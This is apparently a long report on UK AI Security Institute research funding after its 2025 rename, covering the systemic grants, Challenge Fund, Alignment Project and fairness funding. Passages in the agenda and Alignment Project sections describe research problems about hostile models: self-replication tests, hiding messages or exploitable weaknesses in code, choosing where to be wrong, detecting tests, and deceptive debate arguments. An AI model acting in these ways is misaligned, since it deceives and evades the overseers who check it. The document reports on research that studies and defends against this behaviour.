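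The second result is weaker evidence about misinformation than it seems, because only 4,818 of the 662,575 sites in the test's collection came from lists about misinformation, while nearly 650,000 came from lists about phishing, the use of fake sites to steal passwords. The credibility scores in the first test combine ratings from fact-checkers and media organisations, some of which mark outlets down for political bias. Whether those ratings treat left and right alike is a classic question for free-speech research. The answer affects how far anyone should trust the tool, but the team didn't set out to study it.

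The institute funded research that touched on discrimination and speech, which appear in the published work as risks, examples or components. As far as titles and results show, no grant paid for research that made either topic its main question.

### The second phase

The AI Safety Institute meant its £200,000 grants to lead to larger ones. In its first notice, in May 2024, it said it would start with about 20 exploratory grants and then invite bids for "more substantial proposals". The government put the whole fund at £8.5 million and the first phase at £4 million, with the other £4.5 million to follow "in due course". Universities repeated the promise to their researchers. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice for researchers at Cambridge, told them to expect larger awards in future rounds. Officials also listed finding promising subjects for those larger grants among their main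 tests of whether the first phase had succeeded.

The funders never set a date for phase two. When applicants asked how to get its funding, they were told that more information would come later.

The second phase almost certainly never came. The institute's blog covered both the launch and the winners, but it had no post on a second phase as of late October 2026, months after the 12-month projects should have ended. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page listed the systemic programme as closed, with 20 projects under way and no further round on offer. The institute had opened another scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, before it named the systemic winners. That fund had the same £200,000 ceiling, so it did not supply the bigger grants that officials had promised. Some of the subject matter continued within the institute as "societal resilience", one of its priorities from 2025.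 It is unclear what happened to the £4.5 million.

If fairness researchers lost anything that the institute was offering or considering before February 2025, it was most likely phase two. The rename may have been the cause, since officials promised the money under the old name and did not deliver it under the new one. But the promise was not a firm commitment, and the Challenge Fund opened only 19 days after the rename. That is very little time to design a grant scheme from nothing, so officials were probably already planning to spend money in other ways before Kyle spoke.

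A second phase also might not have done much for research on bias. Officials expected to use the results of phase one to decide what to fund next, and no phase-one project was mainly about bias. A fairness researcher would have had to argue for the subject from scratch, competing with up to 20 teams who already knew the institute's staff and had a year's results to show them.

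## The 2025 research agenda and the Challenge Fund

The institute published its first full research agenda on 6 May 2025, nearly three months after the rename. According to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a briefing from techUK, a trade association for technology companies, Kyle said the agenda set out how the institute was "safeguarding our national security". Kyle had already told academics what the institute would not focus on, and the agenda gave them the first detailed list of its priorities.

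The AI Security Institute hoped to draw other researchers and funders into these subjects. *Our Research Agenda* lists three factors that guided its choice of risks to study: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI made it much worse, and whether a government research body was best placed to deal with it. According to the agenda, the programme had also changed in response to government priorities.

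Staff called the agenda a snapshot and said the list of risks might change, but the same document was still on the institute's website in August 2026, and no newer version seems to have appeared. Staff also kept some of their aims and methods secret because the work is sensitive, so they may be working on topics missing from the agenda.

### The six risk areas

Four of the six areas concern hacking, weapons, crime and loss of control:

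- **Cyber misuse** means using AI to attack computer systems. The institute had built more than 80 automated tests of models' hacking skills. It also asked cyber security experts to probe models by hand, because automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker would get out of a model.
- **Dual-use science** covers AI that is good at scientific work and could therefore help someone do harm, for instance with chemical or biological agents. Staff gave no details of this work.
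- **Criminal misuse** covers other crimes. Staff had sent models requests for help with offences such as embezzlement and measured how often the models gave substantial help.
- **Autonomous systems** are those that might take harmful actions without meaningful human oversight. The institute had written 50 tasks to test whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself across the internet.

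Social scientists could contribute to some of this. For example, the institute planned to compare how well novices carry out cyber tasks when they have an AI model and when they have only the internet. But the other two areas, societal resilience and human influence, are mainly about people.

Societal resilience is about what happens as AI spreads through the economy and public life. Staff described it as a new activity for 2025, although it overlaps heavily with the systemic safety grants of the year before. They wanted to find out how businesses, organisations and individuals were using AI, through interviews, case studies and fieldwork as well as statistics. They gave six examples of large-scale risks:

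- people relying too much on AI
- markets or communications becoming unstable when many AI agents interact
- unreliable outputs that endanger health or security
- changes in the labour market that threaten economic stability
- failures in critical infrastructure that has AI in its core systems
- the mass spread of AI-generated content

Human influence research covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people. The institute mostly ran laboratory studies of open attempts to change someone's mind, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and steering that users don't notice. It had also surveyed more than a thousand people, most of whom thought chatbots should avoid expressing emotions and disclose that they are not human. One planned study would test whether people who take a model's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

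### Evaluation and solutions

The institute also wanted to improve the methods for measuring what AI systems can do. One team worked on statistical problems, such as how much confidence to place in a result when a test is too expensive to run more than a few times. Another tried to get the best possible performance out of each model so that officials would not underestimate it. A statistician who had spent years measuring bias in models would have had useful skills for the first team, but would have needed to apply them to a topic other than bias.

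The institute listed safeguards, control and alignment under the heading of solutions. The safeguards team attacked models' defences and looked for better ones. It also studied how people's background and training affect their ability to get round safeguards, which is as much a question for psychologists as for computer scientists. The alignment team concentrated on whether very capable systems can be made honest, and drew on mathematics and cognitive science.

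Staff mentioned grants only in their overview of solutions research, as a way to get academics, non-profits and companies to work on specific problems. The six risk areas described what the institute's own teams studied, and only some of those topics carried over into the Challenge Fund, so academics could not assume that every area was open to applications.

### Testing the agenda on concrete questions

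The headings are broad, so the next table applies them to questions that an academic might propose. "Included" means that staff named the subject, and "borderline" means that it could fit under a heading but might be only a side issue there.

| Research question | Closest heading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI replace workers fast enough to destabilise the economy? | Societal resilience | Included |
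| Do nurses stop checking an AI tool's advice? | Societal resilience | Included |
| How does a flood of AI-generated articles affect public debate? | Societal resilience | Included |
| Can a chatbot change people's political opinions? | Human influence | Included |
| Do lonely people become emotionally dependent on chatbots? | Human influence | Included |
| Are older people easier for AI to deceive? | Human influence | Borderline |
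| Does a chatbot give women worse career advice than men? | Human influence | Borderline |
| Does a chatbot describe one party's policies more favourably? | Human influence | Borderline |
| Does hiring software rank equally qualified applicants differently by ethnicity? | None | No heading |
| Does a welfare system wrongly suspect some groups of fraud more often? | None | No heading |
| Do automated moderators remove lawful posts? | None | No heading |

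The agenda does not contain the terms "bias", "fairness", "discrimination" or "freedom of speech", though staff did not list these subjects as exclusions.

The omission is odd given that staff said their work on societal resilience would focus on the sectors that most affect people's lives, especially where people can't control or consent to their encounters with AI. A benefits claimant whose case goes through fraud-detection software fits that description very well. But unequal treatment is not among their six examples of large-scale risks, and the nearest one, unreliable outputs, is about danger to health or security. This gives medical researchers a better chance of funding than welfare researchers. A diagnostic tool that misses a disease more often in patients with darker skin is unreliable and endangers their health, so a project on it might have been acceptable even if its main question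 was the inequality.

The borderline cases differ from the excluded ones in what the researcher would measure, because staff were interested in how AI affects the people who talk to it. A study of a chatbot that favours one party would fit if it measured whether users' opinions moved, since the institute listed unnoticed political influence as a topic. A study that only compared the chatbot's summaries of rival manifestos would be about political slant, which is not covered by any heading. Likewise, a study of career advice would fit if it followed users to see how they fared, and it could then compare women with men.

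Staff themselves raised one question about group differences. They had designed a game in which a "detective" chats with another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. Humans and chatbots can take either role. One aim was to learn whether some "human subgroups" are more susceptible to deception by AI. This is in a sense a question about inequality, but it concerns groups as possible victims of manipulation, while fairness researchers more often ask how employers, banks or public bodies treat them.

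The institute could have left out some of these topics without any instruction from Kyle. Fairness research fit its criteria poorly, since much of it concerns older software and is already under way at many universities. But staff included over-reliance on machines and the effect of technology on jobs, which universities also study. The categories had also changed since 2023, when officials put bias, discrimination, privacy and manipulation together under societal impacts in the founding paper. In the 2025 agenda, manipulation had its own risk area, and the other three had no heading.

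The institute's director also later wrote, in *Our 2025 year in review*, that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" and that its new name reflected this (Beaumont, 2025). He had joined only a few months earlier, so he had not seen the February decisions himself. Even so, his account is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's claim that the focus had been on security from the start.

### A study of political persuasion

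The institute's largest published study of human influence shows how much politically sensitive work remained possible after the rename. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) investigated how far chatbots can change people's political opinions and what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. Five of the ten authors worked at the institute, and two of those five also had posts at Oxford. The other five were at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The experiments ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025, starting ten weeks before the rename and ending three months after it.

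The team recruited 76,977 adults in Britain through a website that pays research participants. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot, and rated it again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and told the models which position to argue for. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

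On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points. The table shows how much several changes added to the effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
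| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

The last result was a surprise, because many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best. Neither the instruction nor the method of picking replies requires a giant model. A small model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. When the researchers contacted participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

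The claims were often wrong, however. The team used AI to check 466,769 of them, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination the researchers could identify, the chatbot moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and almost 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

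The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. They suspect that errors are a by-product of making so many claims. They also doubt that people would sit through long, dense political discussions without being paid, so the effects outside an experiment may be much smaller.

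Kyle's line on freedom of speech evidently didn't stop the institute from studying how chatbots affect political opinion, and ministers apparently didn't object to this sort of work. Beaumont listed the study among the year's achievements as the institute's first paper in *Science*, and the institute still featured it on its homepage in October 2026.

Research on AI persuasion also continued. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. Its advantage disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers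 at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

The 2026 study also shows how the institute handled differences between groups. The researchers grouped the people being persuaded according to 14 characteristics, including demographic and political ones, and checked whether the AI's lead over human persuaders varied. Only people's existing views on the issue and how much they knew about it made a reliable difference. A fairness researcher might have wanted this kind of analysis, but here it was a check on the main result rather than the purpose of the study.

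An outside academic can learn little about grants from either project. Institute staff worked with university colleagues on both, and some held posts at both the institute and a university. A political scientist without such a connection needed an open funding call that would accept the same question.

### What the Challenge Fund would pay for

The Challenge Fund was the first grant scheme to open under the new name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* put its budget at £5 million, £1 million more than the first phase of the systemic grants. According to the AI Security Institute, each project could receive between £50,000 and £200,000. The systemic grants had required a British organisation to lead, but universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply to the Challenge Fund, so British academics faced many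 more competitors.

Business Wales, the Welsh government's advice service for companies, listed the scheme's four priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The first three match the institute's work on solutions, and only the fourth comes from its list of six risks. Human influence, the subject of the institute's best-known social science, was not a priority when the institute first invited outsiders to apply.

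Computer scientists who work on the models themselves gained from the change. The systemic grants had excluded projects that altered a model. The institute now wanted such projects if they aimed to prevent misuse or keep a system under human oversight, but it did not name reducing bias as an aim.

Sociotechnical researchers could still apply under societal resilience. The agenda's subjects for them were similar to those in the systemic grants, such as hospitals, power grids and over-reliance on AI. But the agenda included nothing like the 2024 suggestions about bias in transport and emergency services. This omission is some evidence for the Ada Lovelace Institute's reading of the rename.

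The institute also welcomed proposals on unlisted topics related to the "safe and secure development" of AI systems. Research on discrimination would have qualified under its founders' definition of safety. But it asked for research that "aligns with AISI's remit". Kyle had made his statement to Parliament only nine days before the fund opened, so any fairness researcher who had followed the news could work out that this remit probably excluded their work, and officials did not have to write an exclusion into the call.

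Two other features of the competition made the remit matter more. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, and the institute itself decided which of these should go further. In the systemic competition, outside reviewers had done the first sift. Those who got through then worked with a research sponsor, an institute scientist who helped them revise the proposal. Both steps gave the institute's staff more influence over the research than in 2024, so there were more points at which ministers' priorities could affect the choice of projects.

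The AI Security Institute revised the fund's priorities in about June. *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announces a refreshed priorities document, "aligned more closely" with the research agenda, and invites people to apply or reapply. It does not list the revised areas. If staff followed the agenda closely, they may have added human influence as a topic, but nothing in the agenda would have led them to add bias.

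### Why the payment terms mattered

At first the institute planned to pay for each project after approving its final report. It said it might agree to earlier payments case by case, but only for work a team had already done.

These terms were a problem for universities because salaries are usually most of the cost of a research project. If a department hired a researcher for a year and the whole project cost £150,000, the university would have to pay the full amount from its own funds and would get it back only after officials approved the report. If they refused, the university would bear the loss. A rich university could afford this if its finance office agreed, but a small charity probably couldn't.

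Three months after the launch, the institute switched to monthly payments in arrears. The university in the same example would wait for about £12,500 at a time, plus whatever built up while officials processed its claims. Staff said they made the change in response to feedback from potential applicants and to ease cash-flow problems, especially for smaller organisations. They also published guidance on which costs they would cover, because many applicants had found the budget confusing.

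The new terms became the model for the institute's next scheme, the Alignment Project. In the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), staff said they would also pay monthly in arrears for this scheme, would consider a single advance payment in exceptional circumstances, and would cover all eligible costs, including the salary of a researcher on a fixed-term contract. One applicant asked whether it was wise to budget for such a researcher, since the projects were short and recruitment takes time, a problem that better payment terms do little to solve.

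The terms applied to every topic, so they can't explain why one subject did better than another within the fund, but they complicate any comparison with the systemic grants. The AI Security Institute reported "over a hundred" applications in the first three months of the Challenge Fund, while the systemic competition had attracted more than 300 in six weeks from British-led teams alone. The new name or the new priorities may have deterred some researchers. Others may have liked the call but been unable to persuade their university to pay for everything in advance. Many may also have been taking their time because there was no early deadline.

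### The awards

The fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), a government website that advertises public contracts and some grants. A second notice there, from 3 July, gives the same deadline. Academics therefore had less than three months to apply after the agenda was published, and less than two after the payment terms changed.

The number of Challenge Fund winners is unclear. The AI Security Institute published the names, organisations and project titles of all 20 winners of the systemic grants, but it does not appear to have done the same for the Challenge Fund. Grants could range from £50,000 to £200,000, so the institute would have made between 25 and 100 awards if it spent the whole £5 million, though it may have spent less.

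*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of the use of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, acknowledges a Challenge Fund grant from the institute titled "Frontier AI in Critical Infrastructure: Empirical Insights for Building Societal Resilience". "Shadow AI" usually means AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The researchers collected participants' accounts of cyber security and resilience, removed identifying details and quoted them sparingly, because the participants might have revealed weaknesses in important systems.

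The project is good evidence that the fund paid for some sociotechnical research, since the team studied workers and organisations by listening to people. It is also a clear example of social research that suited the new priorities, with critical infrastructure and societal resilience both in the title. But one grant is not reliable evidence of how the rest of the money was divided between social scientists and computer scientists, or of whether any went to research that touched on discrimination.

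More papers may still appear. Officials promised in the launch press release to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, but the institute's own timetable allowed 12 weeks for the first sift, four to six for revising the proposal and another 12 for the decision. At that pace, someone who applied on the last day might not have had an answer until late February 2026, and could still have been working on a year-long project at the end of that year.

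On 30 July 2025, two days before the deadline, the institute published the first version of its Q&A on the Alignment Project and encouraged people turned down by the systemic grants or the Challenge Fund to apply. The new scheme had £15 million, three times the Challenge Fund's budget, and offered up to £1 million per project. It also accepted non-technical proposals that matched its priorities. For someone who had proposed a new way to check whether a model is honest, this was a much bigger opportunity than the one they had missed, but someone who wanted to study whether nurses rely too much on AI would first have had to explain how that related to alignment.

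## The Alignment Project and the disciplines it paid for

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025, less than six months after ministers took "safety" out of the institute's name, and became the institute's largest grant programme. It funds outside researchers to work on alignment, which counts as safety, not security, under the institute's founding definitions.

Kyle justified the fund as a way to protect the public from AI's most serious risks, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. In the launch press release, the UK government added the economic argument that people would adopt AI more readily if they could trust it. The fund was large for the field. Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder of technical alignment research, had spent about $12 million on it the year before,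 compared with about $20 million for the new fund. But the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that backs high-risk research, had already put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme.

### Who paid

The fund started with £15 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that six more partners joined in February 2026 and the total rose to £27 million.

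| Type of funder | From the launch | Joined by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK public bodies | The institute, UKRI, ARIA | None |
| Foreign public bodies and research organisations | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropic and investment funds | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

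It is hard to tell how much of the £27 million was British public money. In their February announcements, the institute and the government gave a figure for only one partner, OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. British taxpayers therefore contributed at most £21.4 million, or 79%, and almost certainly less, because twelve other outside partners also contributed. The taxpayers' share could be below half. Amazon and Anthropic had also promised computing time, and it is unclear whether the total includes its value.

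At least one winner, the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, announced that DSIT, a British ministry, had awarded it a grant. DSIT may have been passing on a partner's money, however. The Alignment Project was therefore probably a source of public money for alignment researchers, though a less purely public one than the systemic grants had been.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria before the final decision. An AI company among the funders could therefore have had a say in which academics got money to study the dangers of products like its own. The institute did not say in February whether any company had used this power.

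### Turning a safety argument into academic problems

The fund reached mathematicians and economists because of how the AI Security Institute's alignment team works. The institute explained the method on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers, the day after publishing its 2025 research agenda.

In industries such as nuclear power, operators write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. The alignment team writes rough versions of such arguments for advanced AI and looks for steps that nobody can yet justify. It tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing field, so that an expert can work on it without first learning the rest of the argument. The plan was to find people with the right skills who had never worked on alignment and pay them to start.

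The team's first example was a training method called debate. AI systems argue over the answer to a question, people judge some of the smaller claims, and those judgements determine the reward. If the designers get the rules right, the winning strategy is to give honest and accurate answers. The team began with honesty because a deceptive system could hide what its operators needed to know. People could also ask an honest system whether a planned action would cause harm.

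A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to defend four claims. The table lists a weakness in each and fields whose methods might help address it.

| Claim | What could go wrong | Relevant fields |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to play the game well | A model avoids trying certain behaviour, so training never reinforces it | Learning theory, game theory |
| The game rewards correct answers | A misleading argument is too long to refute, or the human judges are wrong | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
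| The systems behave similarly once people are using them | Real questions differ from those in training | Machine learning |
| Correct answers most of the time are enough | A model chooses when to be wrong | Learning theory, statistics |

Long arguments pose a problem for complexity theorists, who study how much computation a task requires. In some versions of debate, a dishonest system can build a misleading argument in polynomial time, while an honest one needs exponential time to refute it. If, for illustration, the two sides need n² and 2ⁿ steps, then when n is 50 the dishonest side needs 2,500 steps and the honest side about a million billion, which would make lying the better strategy. The team was developing a version of debate to fix this, but warned that a solution might depend on strict assumptions.

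A system that is right most of the time can still be unsafe. Results in learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from examples, typically guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. If ε is 0.001, a system that answers a million questions will get about a thousand wrong. Theorists normally assume that those mistakes are scattered at random, but a sufficiently advanced model with bad intentions might answer every trivial question correctly and make its thousand errors where they would do the most damage.

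The team wanted mathematical proofs that a training method would work given enough data, time and computing power. It thought that experiments on today's models might reveal too little about later ones, and that proving everything about a real system was probably unrealistic. Some readers doubted that debate was the right place to start. One commenter on the post did not expect debate to succeed but thought that many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. The team agreed that this mattered, and estimated that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems.

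### The priority areas

When the fund opened, staff kept the same approach and organised their priorities by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The disciplines included complexity theory, information theory and cryptography, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that staff deliberately chose areas they thought the AI safety community underrated.

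The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* set out two challenges, and every project had to address one of them. The first was to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even if the systems try to. The second was to design systems that do not try to take such actions. Within these challenges, researchers could suggest questions that staff had not listed.

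The alignment team's earlier list of open problems shows what this could mean for people in different departments. One problem suits specialists in information theory and cryptography, who study how to send and conceal messages. If someone asks an AI system to write a program, a vast number of programs might do the job. A hostile model could choose one with a weakness to exploit later, or use its choice to hide a message. The team wanted a method of choosing among acceptable answers that prevents both.

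The team asked learning theorists what change in the training data would make a model behave in a particular bad way. An answer could help developers find the circumstances in which a seemingly safe model would become dangerous.

Cognitive scientists could study the people who judge debates. Human judges may be consistently wrong about certain topics, and an AI system could learn to steer arguments towards those topics. The team proposed treating people as wrong about some unknown fraction of questions, rather than assuming that their errors would cancel out. It would design the debate to report uncertainty whenever those errors could reverse the result. Psychologists could then test which ways of presenting claims help people judge them better.

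In economics, the natural questions are about incentives, such as how to set rules under which an AI system does best by doing what its users want. Two well-known economists won a grant for this kind of work.

The project's advisers also came from several fields. The AI Security Institute listed seven, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the psychologist Marcelo Mattar and Yoshua Bengio, who led the safety report that Kyle had cited to Parliament. None of the seven gave a British university as their affiliation.

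### From 800 applications to 60

The competition attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The next table compares it with the systemic grants, the only earlier scheme for which the institute published full figures. The Alignment Project percentages are calculated from the institute's numbers.

| | Systemic grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
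| Shortlisted | 82 (about 27%) | 101 (under 13%) |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Success rate on the shortlist | 24% | 59% |
| Overall success rate | Under 7% | Under 8% |
| Largest normal grant | £200,000 | £1 million |

Applicants had about the same overall chance of success in both competitions, but about 94% of the unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project were rejected at the first stage, compared with about 78% in the systemic competition. The institute's own research sponsors made the first cut in 2025, replacing the outside reviewers who had made it in 2024.

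Reviewers worked from short applications, which allowed up to 500 words for the problem and approach, another 500 for what the applicants would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. The institute planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. A proposal passed only if reviewers judged it relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and thought the team could deliver it.

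Applicants who failed at this stage got no individual feedback, as the AI Security Institute had warned, so most of the roughly 700 applicants could not know whether they had chosen the wrong subject or written a weak proposal. The lack of feedback also makes it hard for outsiders to tell what the institute counted as alignment research, because the most informative cases would be good proposals that reviewers considered irrelevant.

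An expert panel that excluded the institute's research sponsors assessed the full applications, and a board then made the final choice. Teams that reached this stage had a better than even chance of funding, so most of the selection had happened before any outside expert had a formal role.

The jump in applications may not mean that academics preferred alignment to the subjects of the earlier grants. The maximum award was five times larger, and the institute accepted applicants from any country. Companies could apply too, though they might receive investment in return for shares instead of the grant a university would receive.

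### What the winners proposed

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page puts the first round's awards at more than £27 million. That is an average of about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, more than twice the maximum for a systemic grant.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues are applying two areas of economic theory, mechanism design and information design, to AI. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result, and information design concerns who should know what. One part of the project models how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time. In another, the economists study what kinds of control become possible when an AI agent can be built to forget information. A human consultant who has seen a client's secret prices can't simply forget them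 before advising a competitor, but such an agent could.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal settings during training. A model can fit its training data in many ways, and developers can't easily predict which one an ordinary optimiser will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had previously developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The new project will test it on larger models and examine whether more predictable training also gives people more control, such as the ability to steer a model away from simple but misaligned solutions. The question of control is the important one for alignment, because better predictions alone would not make a model safe.

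LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers also want the system to track where information came from and how far to trust it. Bengio founded LawZero and was also one of the fund's advisers. The institute had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and it described the advisers' job as guiding the research focus, not choosing winners. Those statements don't establish what part, if any, he played in the competition that his organisation won.

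The ELLIS Institute's grant pays five researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. If a model behaved well only during tests, its safety results would be worthless. The team plans to measure this ability, find ways to reduce it and publish its data and code.

*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, an announcement from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes two more winning projects. Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The second project comes closest to fairness research, since preference data comes from particular people and may represent others badly. But Stanford's description is about whether the preferences are honest and doesn't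 mention whose they are.

These projects support the institute's claim that it looked beyond computer science. But they have little to do with the hospitals, councils and workplaces where much of the research under the systemic grants was set. The economists come closest to a sociotechnical subject, because they plan to study both AI systems and the institutions around them.

### British universities in a global competition

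The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcement gives no breakdown by country, so it does not show how many British universities won or how much they received.

The institute chose the projects by Bergemann and Morris, Silverstein and Ganguli, and LawZero to illustrate the range of its awards. Those three and two others at Stanford have North American leaders, and the sixth is German. These six are not a random sample, since officials promoting an international fund had good reason to show off famous foreign winners. British universities may have done much better among the other 54.

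Unlike the systemic competition, the Alignment Project had rules that gave British academics no advantage. A complexity theorist at Leeds had a new source of money for a question about debate, but had to compete with people at Stanford and Yale. Most of the money could therefore go elsewhere, even when the fund made a subject newly fundable for British departments.

Whether funding research abroad is a fault depends on the project's purpose. If ministers mainly wanted to solve the alignment problem, they had little reason to care where the researchers worked, since Britain would benefit from a safer model built on Californian research. If they wanted British departments to hire alignment researchers and train students, a grant to Tübingen did much less to help. Ministers claimed both purposes, describing alignment as a global effort and also saying the project would help researchers from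 Britain shape the field.

### Hiring, contracts and publication

The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while coalition-funded projects in general could last six months to two years. Six months is too short for many academic projects, because a university often needs several months to advertise a research post, interview candidates and wait for the new hire to leave another job.

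The timetable made this worse. The institute expected to notify winners between 5 and 19 November 2025, gave them two weeks to sign the agreement and wanted work to begin within two weeks of signing. A department notified on the last day would have been expected to start by about 17 December. During a public webinar, one applicant complained that this left no time to recruit anyone.

Staff replied that applicants could include recruitment time in their plans, that the institute would not reject a strong proposal for that reason alone, and that they could allow a March 2026 start where necessary. The ELLIS Institute's grant lasts two years, four times the longest period recommended for the AI Security Institute's own money, so the limits were more flexible than the guidance suggested. But a researcher who read only the guidance might have concluded that the scheme suited teams with staff already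 in place, and not applied.

Other terms favoured people with secure jobs. A PhD student could work on a project but could lead one only if the university employed them, and the grant would not cover a full four-year doctorate. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the funding agreement would end. Because the institute again paid monthly in arrears, a university with a £1 million grant spread evenly over two years would have to cover about £42,000 at a time.

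Alignment Project researchers were less certain to be able to publish than winners of the systemic grants, who had to publicise their findings. The institute said it would settle any restrictions case by case, depending on the project and the funding source. This approach may be sensible for research that could help someone defeat a safety measure, but a young academic who needs published papers to get a permanent job would want to agree the terms before starting.

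The fund offered successful teams cloud computing on a scale "beyond typical academic reach" and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. A team that wanted to train models might not have been able to do its project without the computing, though it might add little for a mathematician.

### The second round

In February 2026, the government and the institute both promised that a second round would open that summer. By August, the institute had written on the project's website, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026".

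One likely explanation is a lack of money. If the first round really used more than £27 million, it used everything the partners had announced, and a second round would have needed new contributions.

The institute was also losing people who had run the fund. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit alignment organisation. Other members of the alignment team joined him, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the new organisation's June 2026 launch announcement. Without them, it would be hard to repeat a competition in which institute scientists review hundreds of proposals and advise every shortlisted team. However, neither Irving nor the institute appears to have linked the departures to the cancelled round.

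The new organisation soon had a $160M grant, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the organisation's only initial funder. Because the grant is private money, it can't replace a public competition for academics.

The institute still expected to run more academic grant programmes, but named no subject, budget or date. All three of its existing schemes had closed by then, the last on 10 September 2025, and no new one appears to have opened since. By December 2026, academics in every field, including alignment, had probably gone more than a year without an open competition at the institute. The Treasury's extra £120 million could pay for one, but ministers did not promise any of it to universities.

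## Where the rename left funding for fairness research

When Kyle ruled out a focus on bias, he said DSIT was already dealing with it through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition. The competition had stopped accepting applications more than 14 months earlier, so fairness researchers could not take their proposals there.

### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

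According to Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge Applicant Briefing* (2023), applications were open from 16 October to 13 December 2023, and projects had to start by 1 May 2024 and end by 31 March 2025. Kyle was describing these projects when he told UK Parliament on 24 February 2025 that "we're supporting" work on bias, five weeks before they had to end.

Sunak's government had set up the competition through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which led government work on trustworthy uses of data and AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, advised the winners. British universities could lead projects, as could companies, charities and public bodies. Each project could receive up to £130,000 from a pot of £400,000, although DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge*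 (2025) put the total at over £465,000.

Applicants to the competition had to take a sociotechnical approach. They could work on a hospital prediction model that the organisers chose, or on a system of their own. Unlike the institute's systemic grants, the competition let them rebuild a model to make it fairer, as long as they also studied the people and institutions around it. For many fairness researchers, this made it a better source of public funding than anything the institute offered.

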